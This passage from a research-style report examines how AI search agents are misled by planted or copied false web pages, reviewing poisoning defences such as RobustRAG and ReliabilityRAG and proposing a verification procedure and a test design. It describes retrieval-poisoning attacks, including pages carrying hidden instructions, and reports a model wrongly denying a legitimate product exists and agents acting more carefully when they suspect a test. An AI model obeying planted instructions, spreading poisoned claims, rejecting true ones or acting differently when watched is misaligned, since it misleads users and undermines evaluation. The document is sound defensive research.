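Xiang and colleagues mainly tested the safeguard on sets of ten pages, one of them planted. On short-answer questions, false passages misled two small models 37% to 80% of the time without the safeguard and 9% to 15% with its keyword version. The method guaranteed a correct answer to only 26% to 38% of these questions, depending on the model, the version and the question set, and to none of them when five of the ten pages were planted. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as reading the pages together.

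It also assumes that one page can answer the question. An agent that has to combine a safety certificate from one record with delivery dates from another would get "I don't know" for both. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into parts and running the method on each, but they didn't test this.

Keywords also lose detail, which matters for a long report. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, avoid this by using the separate answers only to choose which pages the model should read:

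1. The model answers the question from each page separately, as before.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest set of pages with no contradictions between them. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
4. The model reads the full text of those pages together and answers.

If pages 1, 2 and 3 give 45 minutes and pages 4 and 5 give 60, ReliabilityRAG keeps the first three. In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from ten documents, one of them corrupt. The biographies scored 78 or 79 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 60 or 61 with RobustRAG. When none of the documents was corrupt, the model scored 81 without a safeguard but still only 61 with RobustRAG, so nearly all of RobustRAG's loss came from the safeguard itself. The corrupt documents in this test contained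 hidden instructions, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false facts.

They also prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt, the chance that a corrupt one gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that the model checking for contradictions makes few mistakes, and that its mistakes are independent. With eight honest documents, for example, it must wrongly flag fewer than about 6% of honest pairs as contradictory. The model they used is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, so a real system may not meet this condition.

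The method seems to tolerate mistakes better than the proof requires. With a corrupt document at the top of the results, randomly reversing 30% of the contradiction verdicts lowered accuracy on one set of questions by only four percentage points, from 68% to 64%.

### When most of the pages are wrong

Both guarantees depend on corrupt pages being a minority of the top search results. That assumption is reasonable for a well-covered subject, where getting many pages into the top results is difficult, but not for a data void.

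Ordinary copying can also create a false majority without any planted pages. Suppose four shopping sites copy the manufacturer's figure of 60 minutes, and a laboratory that timed the battery reports 45. ReliabilityRAG would keep the four copies and discard the only page based on a test. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority. When several views are defensible, it still favours one of them and uses search rank to break ties.

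Removing duplicates doesn't solve this, because a language model can word every copy differently. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) provides groups of six passages, with every passage in a group supporting the same false answer. Two passages from the same group share, on average, only about a third of their combined vocabulary, so a filter that looks for near-identical text would probably miss the connection. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which describes a multi-layer defence that includes a vote, says that voting rules become less reliable once corrupt documents are in the majority.

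Even one planted document can sometimes defeat a defence based on voting. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested such an attack against a defence that follows RobustRAG's design. The defence reduced the attack's success on all three question sets, but it still succeeded on 43%, 39% and 20% of questions. These results don't contradict the guarantee, which covers only questions where the right answer has a large enough lead among honest pages.

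It would be better to count votes by original source instead of by page. RobustRAG already lets a developer group several pages to produce one answer, but it groups pages that are adjacent in the search results. If it grouped copies together instead, the four shopping sites would share one vote and the laboratory would have the other. A tie describes that evidence better than a four-to-one majority, and it gives the agent a reason to find out how each side got its figure.

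### Scoring the sources

Another approach gives more weight to credible sources, and Shen and colleagues describe two systems that use it. CrAM uses a separate program to score each document's credibility, then reduces the model's attention to words from low-scoring documents. RA-RAG estimates each source's reliability in advance, then gives reliable sources more weight in a vote.

Both methods depend on the quality of the scores. Shen and colleagues object that nobody has shown RA-RAG to withstand deliberate attacks. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that attacks on systems using CrAM often succeeded more than 30% of the time. A weighted vote still counts each copy separately, so ten mediocre sites repeating one press release can outvote a good laboratory.

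A developer could instead get scores from an outside organisation. In May, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show a reliability score next to every source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. Novaknown points out that the extension is an add-on, not a warning built into the chatbots. The reader sees the score after the model has written its answer, so the score can't stop the model from relying on a bad source.

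In June, NewsGuard (2026) went further and launched its own chatbot, which draws only on 12,000 publishers that its journalists have vetted. This keeps out most planted pages, including those on sites that nobody has yet identified as unreliable. A list of sites to exclude misses those unidentified sites, which may be one reason excluding 191 known sites changed so little in GDI's small trial.

The main objection to both products is that they rate publishers, not individual claims. A newspaper can meet all nine of NewsGuard's journalistic criteria and still print an invented nickname for the coati. An unrated hobbyist with a stopwatch may have the only real measurement of a battery. An agent restricted to rated news publishers would also miss most court records, datasets and scientific papers, and any agent that relies on NewsGuard's ratings adopts the company's view of good journalism.

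Ratings are still useful for judging a publisher the agent doesn't know, particularly one whose site looks like a local newspaper. They should affect how much weight the agent gives to a source's unsupported claims, but not whether it looks at the evidence on a page.

### The cost of rejecting true claims

An agent that rejected every claim would have an adoption rate of zero but be useless. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in Chen and colleagues' experiment, was closer to such an agent than its perfect score suggests, because it denied that OpenClaw existed in 8 of 10 cases without false pages. GPT-5.4-mini answered sensibly in all ten of those cases, but when the team planted pages about an invented add-on, it recommended the add-on in all ten cases and gave the command to install it.

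Ten questions about one product can't show how common wrongful rejection is. Even for questions of this kind, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. But even a low rate can do more harm than good when most claims are true. Take a safeguard that stops 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones:

| Share of 1,000 claims that are false | False claims stopped | True claims rejected |
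|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 48 |
| 50% | 400 | 25 |

The same safeguard is worth having in a subject full of planted pages and may not be worth having elsewhere. It also depends on the cost of each mistake. If stating a true claim as fact brings a benefit B, stating a false one does harm C, and leaving the claim out does neither, the agent should state it as fact only if:

probability that the claim is true > C / (B + C)

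If the harm equals the benefit, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times as great, it is 90%.

An agent can avoid much of this trade-off by saying who makes the claim and what supports it. "The manufacturer says the battery lasts 60 minutes, and a search found no independent test" is useful to a shopper and remains true even if the battery lasts only 45 minutes. Claude could have said it couldn't confirm whether an OpenClaw add-on was safe, without denying that the product was legitimate.

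### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. Experiments support some of its parts, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. State the claim precisely enough that evidence could count against it, including the number, the date and the group it describes. "Batteries wear out quickly" is too vague to check.
2. Trace the claim to its root. The agent follows links and credits backwards and compares the wording at each step, until it reaches data or the trail ends. ChatGPT did part of this when NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It answered that the figures "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts".
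3. Group the pages by root, and count each group once. If several pages give the same figure without a source, the agent should put them in one group unless it finds signs of separate work, because even a small chance of copying removes most of the value of their agreement.
4. Grade each root. The agent asks how its author could know, what the author might gain, and what outsiders say about them, then records a likelihood ratio. An outside rating can help here. Signs of machine authorship matter mainly when the agent can't find out whether anyone checked the text.
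5. Look for evidence that would be different if the claim were false. The agent searches for the question without mentioning the figure, looks for contrary results, and uses a second search tool in case the first one's results are polluted.
6. Set a confidence level by combining the ratios, then compare it with the threshold. Above the threshold, the agent can state the claim as fact. Below it, the agent attributes the claim to its root or, if the claim has almost no support, says so.
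7. Report what it didn't check, next to the claim and not in a general disclaimer at the end.

If the agent finds a new page while it is writing, it should go back to the second step, because false documents did the most damage when they arrived after the last search.

Developers shouldn't rely on instructions alone. Chen and colleagues argue that systems should track where claims come from and check whether sources are independent, with instructions as a supplement. For example, the software could withhold a claim from the model that writes the report until another model has filled in a field for the claim's original source. "Unknown" would be an acceptable entry, but the writing model would then have to note this in the report.

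Following all seven steps for every sentence would make most reports slow and expensive, so the effort should depend on what happens if the claim is wrong:

| If the claim is wrong | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Little happens, as with a minor historical detail | Open the page, find the passage and name the source |
| The reader could waste money or time | Trace the claim to its root and search once for contrary evidence |
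| The reader could lose their health, savings or legal rights, or install harmful software | Follow all seven steps, have a separate model check the result, and name someone the reader can ask |

The agent should also move down a row if the subject is new, if very few people have written about it, or if whoever made the claim profits from it.

### Nine pages, two roots

Consider an invented example, with invented numbers, in which a user is deciding whether to buy a cordless vacuum cleaner and asks how long the batteries last. The agent finds nine pages saying that one in three owners has to replace the battery within three years.

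The agent first restates the claim in a form it can check: between 28% and 38% of all owners replace the battery within three years. Before considering the pages, it gives this a one in five chance of being true, or prior odds of 1 to 4, based on what it knows about similar products.

Five of the pages link to a press release from a company that sells replacement batteries. A sixth has no link but gives the press release's exact figure, 33.4%, so the agent groups it with those five. The other three cite a consumer association's 2025 survey of 2,000 people. When the agent opens the survey, it finds a figure of 31%, but only for owners who vacuum at least three times a week, a condition all three pages omit.

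The agent grades the two roots differently. The battery company polled its own mailing list, which is full of people who have needed a battery, so it would probably have got a high figure whatever the truth was. The agent therefore gives its survey a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The association published its questions and sells no batteries, but frequent users wear batteries out faster, so its survey is only moderate evidence about owners in general and gets a ratio of 3.

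Next, the agent looks for evidence that would differ if the claim were false. Several manufacturers guarantee their batteries for two years, but they might do so whether a tenth or a third of owners needed a new one by the third year, so the guarantees are almost useless as evidence. Repair shop records would be more useful, but the agent searches for them with two tools and finds none. Few shops publish such records, so finding none counts only slightly against the claim, with a ratio of 0.9.

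Multiplying these together gives:

posterior odds = 1/4 × 1.2 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.81

That is a probability of about 45%. It may be slightly too high, because both surveys relied on owners' memories and could share the same error. If the agent had treated the nine pages as independent, with a ratio of only 2 each, it would have reached odds of 128 to 1, or more than 99%.

At 45%, the agent shouldn't state the claim as fact, even if a mistake would do no more harm than a correct answer would do good. But the survey still has something useful to tell a buyer, so the agent should write:

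"In a consumer association's 2025 survey, 31% of owners who vacuumed at least three times a week said they had replaced the battery within three years. The common claim that a third of all owners do so comes from a battery seller's poll of its own mailing list. A search found no repair records to check either figure."

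## How should an agent's handling of sources be tested?

A good test would give an agent true and false claims and check whether it believes the true ones for good reasons. Most existing tests measure something narrower, such as whether the agent's links work or whether the cited pages support its sentences. None of the main tests varies whether a person or a machine wrote a page, and only two recent ones deal with copying.

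### Links, support and belief

Suppose a report says that a vacuum cleaner's battery lasts 60 minutes and cites the manufacturer. The link works, and the page gives that figure, so it supports the sentence. But if the battery lasts 45 minutes, the page shouldn't be believed. A test that checks only whether the link works and whether the page supports the sentence would still give this citation a perfect score.

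In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. They then fetched the cited pages and had a model compare them with the reports. For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported the specific claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The team calls this last measure "Fact Check", but it doesn't establish whether the claim or the page is true.

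The cited pages supported a smaller share of the agents' claims as the agents searched more. With a limit of two tool calls, they supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims, compared with 17% at a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. The scoring rule may explain some of the drop, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. An agent can therefore lose marks for sentences that it never meant the source to support.

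In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public AI search tools and research agents in August 2025. They didn't check whether the answers were right. Among the deep research modes, the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. The 12.5% figure needs checking because GPT-5 is also reported at exactly 87.5% on three other measures, which could be a coincidence or a mistake.

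One of those measures, "source necessity", is the share of listed sources that an answer needs to support all its supportable statements. It penalises corroboration as well as padding. If two laboratories independently time the same battery and the agent cites both, one of the two sources counts as unnecessary.

### Rating the sources themselves

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 3,996 web sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. A model rated each source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, named authorship, domain authority and clear layout. GPT-5's sources scored highest, at 89 out of 100, and those from the search tool Tavily scored lowest, at 78. Ordinary Google results came seventh, with 80. One of the researchers works at GenseeAI, whose own search tool came third.

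These scores partly measure how respectable a page looks. A page gets top marks for accuracy if it cites primary sources, and for authorship if it names an author with checkable credentials. A planted paper from an invented institute might score well on both, while an anonymous hobbyist's stopwatch test would score badly.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) rated the credibility of assistants' sources and checked whether cited pages supported the assistants' statements. They put 100 claims to four assistants, posing as either a sceptic or a believer. Credible sites made up 86% of Perplexity's rated sources, 80% of Qwen Chat's, 75% of GPT-4o's and 71% of GPT-5's. Low-credibility sites made up at most 2.3% for any assistant. The share of factual statements supported by cited pages ranged from 74% for Qwen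 Chat to 86% for Perplexity.

The credibility figures exclude unrated sites, which are the ones an agent most needs to judge for itself. All 100 claims also came from lists of debunked claims, so an assistant that called everything false would be right every time. These claims therefore can't be used to measure how often an assistant rejects true ones.

### Changing the evidence

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) controlled the evidence by replacing the search tool with a model that wrote one new document for each search. They varied how often the documents looked trustworthy, were relevant and were factually correct. They ran 12 systems on 400 questions under seven conditions, for a total of 33,600 runs.

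Some agents almost entirely ignored how sources looked. Search-R1 answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly whether its documents looked respectable or came from sensationalist junk sites. The facts in those documents were correct, so it was right to use them. The study's main score credits an agent for declining to answer when a source looks unreliable. That choice is defensible, but it can reward agents for rejecting correct information.

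A model wrote all the documents, so the study can't show how agents treat human writing. The false documents also weren't written to agree with one another, so the study doesn't cover sources that copy one another.

Two studies from autumn 2026 cover copying. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. All had already passed a check for correctness, but 33.2% relied on several citations that weren't independent of each other.

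The team then built a benchmark of 1,160 answers with their retrieved pages to test how well a model can grade an agent's use of evidence on a seven-point scale. The best model gave the right grade 87% of the time. One drawback of the scale for testing agents is that it caps an answer at 3 out of 7 if its sources all share one root, even when the agent admits this to its reader.

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) added short passages to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each added passage stated an answer without evidence, and the true and false versions differed only in the answer. With eight false copies, small open models and search agents abandoned 58% to 73% of the answers they had got right. Eight true copies raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. The agents seemed to follow repeated answers whether they were right or wrong, and a test with only true copies would have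 made this look like an improvement.

Recording what the agents retrieved helped show where they went wrong. Across three agents, the share of runs that found the primary passage fell from 53–72% with one false copy to 20–31% with eight. With eight copies, agents that found the passage switched to the false answer 25–34% of the time, compared with 70–85% for those that didn't. Much of the copies' effect therefore came from making agents less likely to find the primary passage. These were fairly small models, and newer agents may search more persistently.

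| Study | Checks support for cited claims | Uses known true and false claims | Compares copies with independent pages | Varies human and machine authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jin and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Yes | False only | No | No |
| Rousseau and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
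| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Yes | Copies only | No |

### A proposed test

Nobody has run the test design proposed below. It builds on Synthetic Web, SearchGEO and an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, all of which placed false pages among an agent's search results.

Each case concerns an invented product in a sealed copy of the web. A user might ask how long a certain vacuum cleaner's battery lasts, and three pages say 60 minutes. A laboratory's table of timings, which takes some effort to find, settles the question. Four things vary independently, which makes 16 combinations:

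| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the claim | The laboratory measured 60 minutes | The laboratory measured 45 minutes |
| Author of the three pages | A person | A language model |
| Relationship between them | One test and two rewritten copies | Three separate tests |
| Appearance | Papers from a research institute | Forum posts |

The experimenters change whether the claim is true by editing only the laboratory's table. The three pages stay the same word for word, so the agent can't infer the answer from their style. In one condition, Yang and colleagues similarly edited the primary passage so that a different answer became correct.

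Every test case that contains a false claim needs evidence, which the agent could find, that the claim is false. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes planting false records in a task for Claude Opus 5, which had no independent evidence that they were false. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that a model that accepts such a record may just be doing the task competently. In the proposed test, the agent could check a figure against the laboratory's table, so accepting a false one would be a mistake.

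The copies also need to contain a sign of copying, such as a credit, a link or the same misspelled product name, so that an agent can tell them apart from separate tests.

Three separate tests would rarely produce the same wrong result, so the cases in which all three wrongly give 60 minutes are artificial. These cases are still necessary, because an agent could otherwise score well by assuming that independent pages are always right.

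A test needs both true machine-written pages and false human-written pages. Without them, an agent could reject anything that resembled machine writing, never check a claim, and still get a perfect score. If a model wrote half of the true pages and half of the false ones, the same agent would accept half the false claims and reject half the true ones.

Writers could produce the human-written pages from the same fact sheets the model uses, under supervision so that they don't use a model. Both sets of pages should be about the same length.

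In this test, a source's appearance and authorship are unrelated to whether its claims are true, so the results measure how much an agent relies on those cues. The results can't be used to decide how much an agent should rely on them on the real web, where a research institute is probably more reliable than an anonymous forum member.

### What to measure

Two measures count the agent's mistakes:

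adoption rate = false claims the agent asserts as its own conclusion / false claims tested

wrongful rejection rate = true claims the agent denies or declines to endorse / true claims tested

If the agent writes only "reviewers say 60 minutes" when the laboratory's table confirms the figure, that counts as declining to endorse it. Some of these failures will come from poor searching rather than suspicion, so the results should separate runs that retrieved the table from runs that didn't.

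After the agent has finished its report, the experimenters ask it for the probability that the claim is true. They can then calculate the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the probability an agent gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a false claim a 90% chance scores 0.9², or 0.81. If it gives a true claim the same chance, it scores 0.01. An agent that always answers 90% but is right only 70% of the time averages 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81), which is no better than always answering 50%.

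The test has to use the probability that the agent states in its answer. Some researchers instead calculate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, but *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that copying inflates this measure in search agents. A model assigns high probabilities to words it copies from a page, whether or not the page is right. Across 20 combinations of models and question sets, confidence scores on impossible questions were 82% to 97% of the peak score.

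To find out whether the agent can recognise copies, the experimenters need extra cases with no laboratory table. They run each case with one page, with that page and two copies, and with three separate tests:

confidence gained from copies = average confidence with the page and two copies − average confidence with one page

confidence gained from independent sources = average confidence with three separate tests − average confidence with one page

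Copies should barely raise the agent's confidence in the claim, while independent sources should clearly raise it. Suppose the claim starts at even odds and each separate test has a likelihood ratio of 4. One test raises the probability to 80%, and adding two copies of it leaves the probability at 80%. Three separate tests give odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%. An agent can't know these ratios exactly, but if it answered 80% after one test, 95% after adding two copies and 98% after three separate tests, it would be treating copies almost like new evidence. The first page should be fairly weak evidence, because an agent that is already at 97% after reading it has little room to gain confidence.

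*GraphEcho* (2026) uses a similar contrast for models that reason over networks of linked facts. One condition repeats a single supporting fact in several forms, while another provides five separate origins.

The last measure is how often the agent finds where a claim came from:

root-finding rate = cases in which the agent names the correct root or roots / cases in which it could have found them

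This rate can reveal a lucky guess. Yu and colleagues point out that a correct answer may not come from valid reasoning. For example, an agent that guesses 60 minutes without tracing the figure would be right in half the cases here.

### An agent that distrusts everything

An agent that refused to believe anything would score perfectly on adoption rate and on confidence gained from copies. Its failure would show in the wrongful rejection rate, because it would reject every true claim, and in the confidence it gained from independent sources, which would be zero.

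Other crude strategies leave different patterns:

| Strategy | Adoption rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Gain from copies | Gain from independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust everything | 0% | 100% | None | None |
| Believe whatever most pages say | 100% | 0% | Large | Large |
| Believe people and reject machines | 50% | 50% | None | None |
| Trace every claim to its roots | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near zero | Large |

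The Brier score, where lower is better, only partly detects an agent that doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. If half the claims are true, an agent that gives every claim a 0% chance of being true scores 0.5. But an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25, which is better than an agent that is often confidently wrong.

A single combined score would hide these patterns. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* recommends setting limits for both safety and usefulness before running an experiment. For instance, a developer could test the seven-step procedure proposed earlier by running the same agent with and without it. The developer might require the procedure to cut the adoption rate by at least 10 percentage points without raising wrongful rejection by more than five points.

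### A sealed web or the live one?

In a sealed web, experimenters know what is true, control every page and can repeat the test. But they can't learn whether a commercial search tool would have found the pages. A test on the live web would show this, but planting false pages there could mislead real people, and AI tools may keep citing the pages after they are deleted, as they did with Liu and colleagues' articles.

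Most of the test should therefore take place in a sealed web, with a smaller part on the live web, where the experimenters publish no new pages. For the live part, people would choose recent claims, trace each to its original source, and save every page the agent reads. The results would show whether the agent's sealed-web performance carries over to the live web, though the experimenters couldn't isolate the cause of each mistake.

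Agents can also answer from memory. When Rousseau and colleagues made every document false, GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly, probably because it had learned many of the answers during training. On BrowseComp-Plus, a newer and harder question set, nearly all of the systems' correct answers disappeared. Experimenters should therefore run each question without a search tool and drop any that the model can usually answer.

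Invented products avoid most of this problem, but they resemble data voids, so the results may overstate how easy the agent is to fool about familiar products. The live claims can partly correct for this if some of them concern well-known subjects.

An agent may also notice that it is being tested and become unusually careful. Zhao and colleagues made added pages harder to recognise by matching them to the style of the pages around them, placing them at random positions, and keeping their number the same across types of case. The proposed test could take the same precautions and hide each case among millions of ordinary archived pages.

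The experimenters should then check whether a simple classifier can tell true cases from false ones from the pages' text alone. Yang and colleagues did this for their copies and got scores of 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so identical wording didn't remove every clue. The experimenters should also search the agent's visible reasoning for remarks about being in a test, and report the results with and without the runs that contain them.

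### Checking the judge

A model will probably have to judge whether each report asserts the claim, because there will be too many reports for people to read. Existing studies have checked their judges on small samples:

- Jin and colleagues compared their judge with two graduate students on 45 pages. They describe its average errors as within half a point, but their own figures give 0.91 points for how up to date a page was. They also used these pages to choose the judge's worked examples, so it may do worse on new ones.
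- Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions.
- Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had people repeat 100 checks of whether a page supported a statement. The correlation with the judge was 0.62, which they call moderate.

An imperfect judge makes real differences between agents look smaller. Suppose the judge correctly flags 90% of the reports that adopt the claim being tested and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If two agents' true adoption rates were 20% and 30%, their measured rates would be 26% and 34%, so the gap would shrink from ten points to eight.

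People should therefore grade a few hundred reports that nobody used to develop the judge, including many of each kind of answer. The experimenters can then correct the adoption rates for the judge's errors with the same formula they would use for an AI-text detector. The judge should also come from a different company than the agent, in case models grade output from their own company's models too leniently.

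The proposed test relies less on a judge than most existing tests do, because software can compare the root that the agent names with the correct one, and the stated probabilities need no interpretation.

### How many cases?

A test that is too small can easily miss a useful improvement. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the procedure cuts the adoption rate from 30% to 20%. The number of false claims needed in each arm, with and without the procedure, is approximately:

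n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two adoption rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

With 100 false claims per arm, the developer would detect the difference about 38% of the time. Distinguishing 20% from 25% would take about 1,090 false claims per arm. With the imperfect judge described above, the original comparison would need about 510 per arm instead of 290.

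Measuring how often an agent wrongly rejects true claims requires a separate set of true claims. If the rate is about 5% in both arms of the test, about 300 true claims per arm would give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points.

A developer may also want to know whether one agent treats human and machine writing differently. Testing this takes about 290 false and 290 true claims of each kind, or 1,160 cases in total, which is about 73 for each of the 16 combinations. Testing whether machine authorship matters more when the pages are copies would take roughly four times as many cases to detect a difference of the same size.

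Running the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for writing more cases. If a test runs 29 questions ten times each, and results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 290 runs are worth only about 53 independent cases by the formula for sources with related errors.
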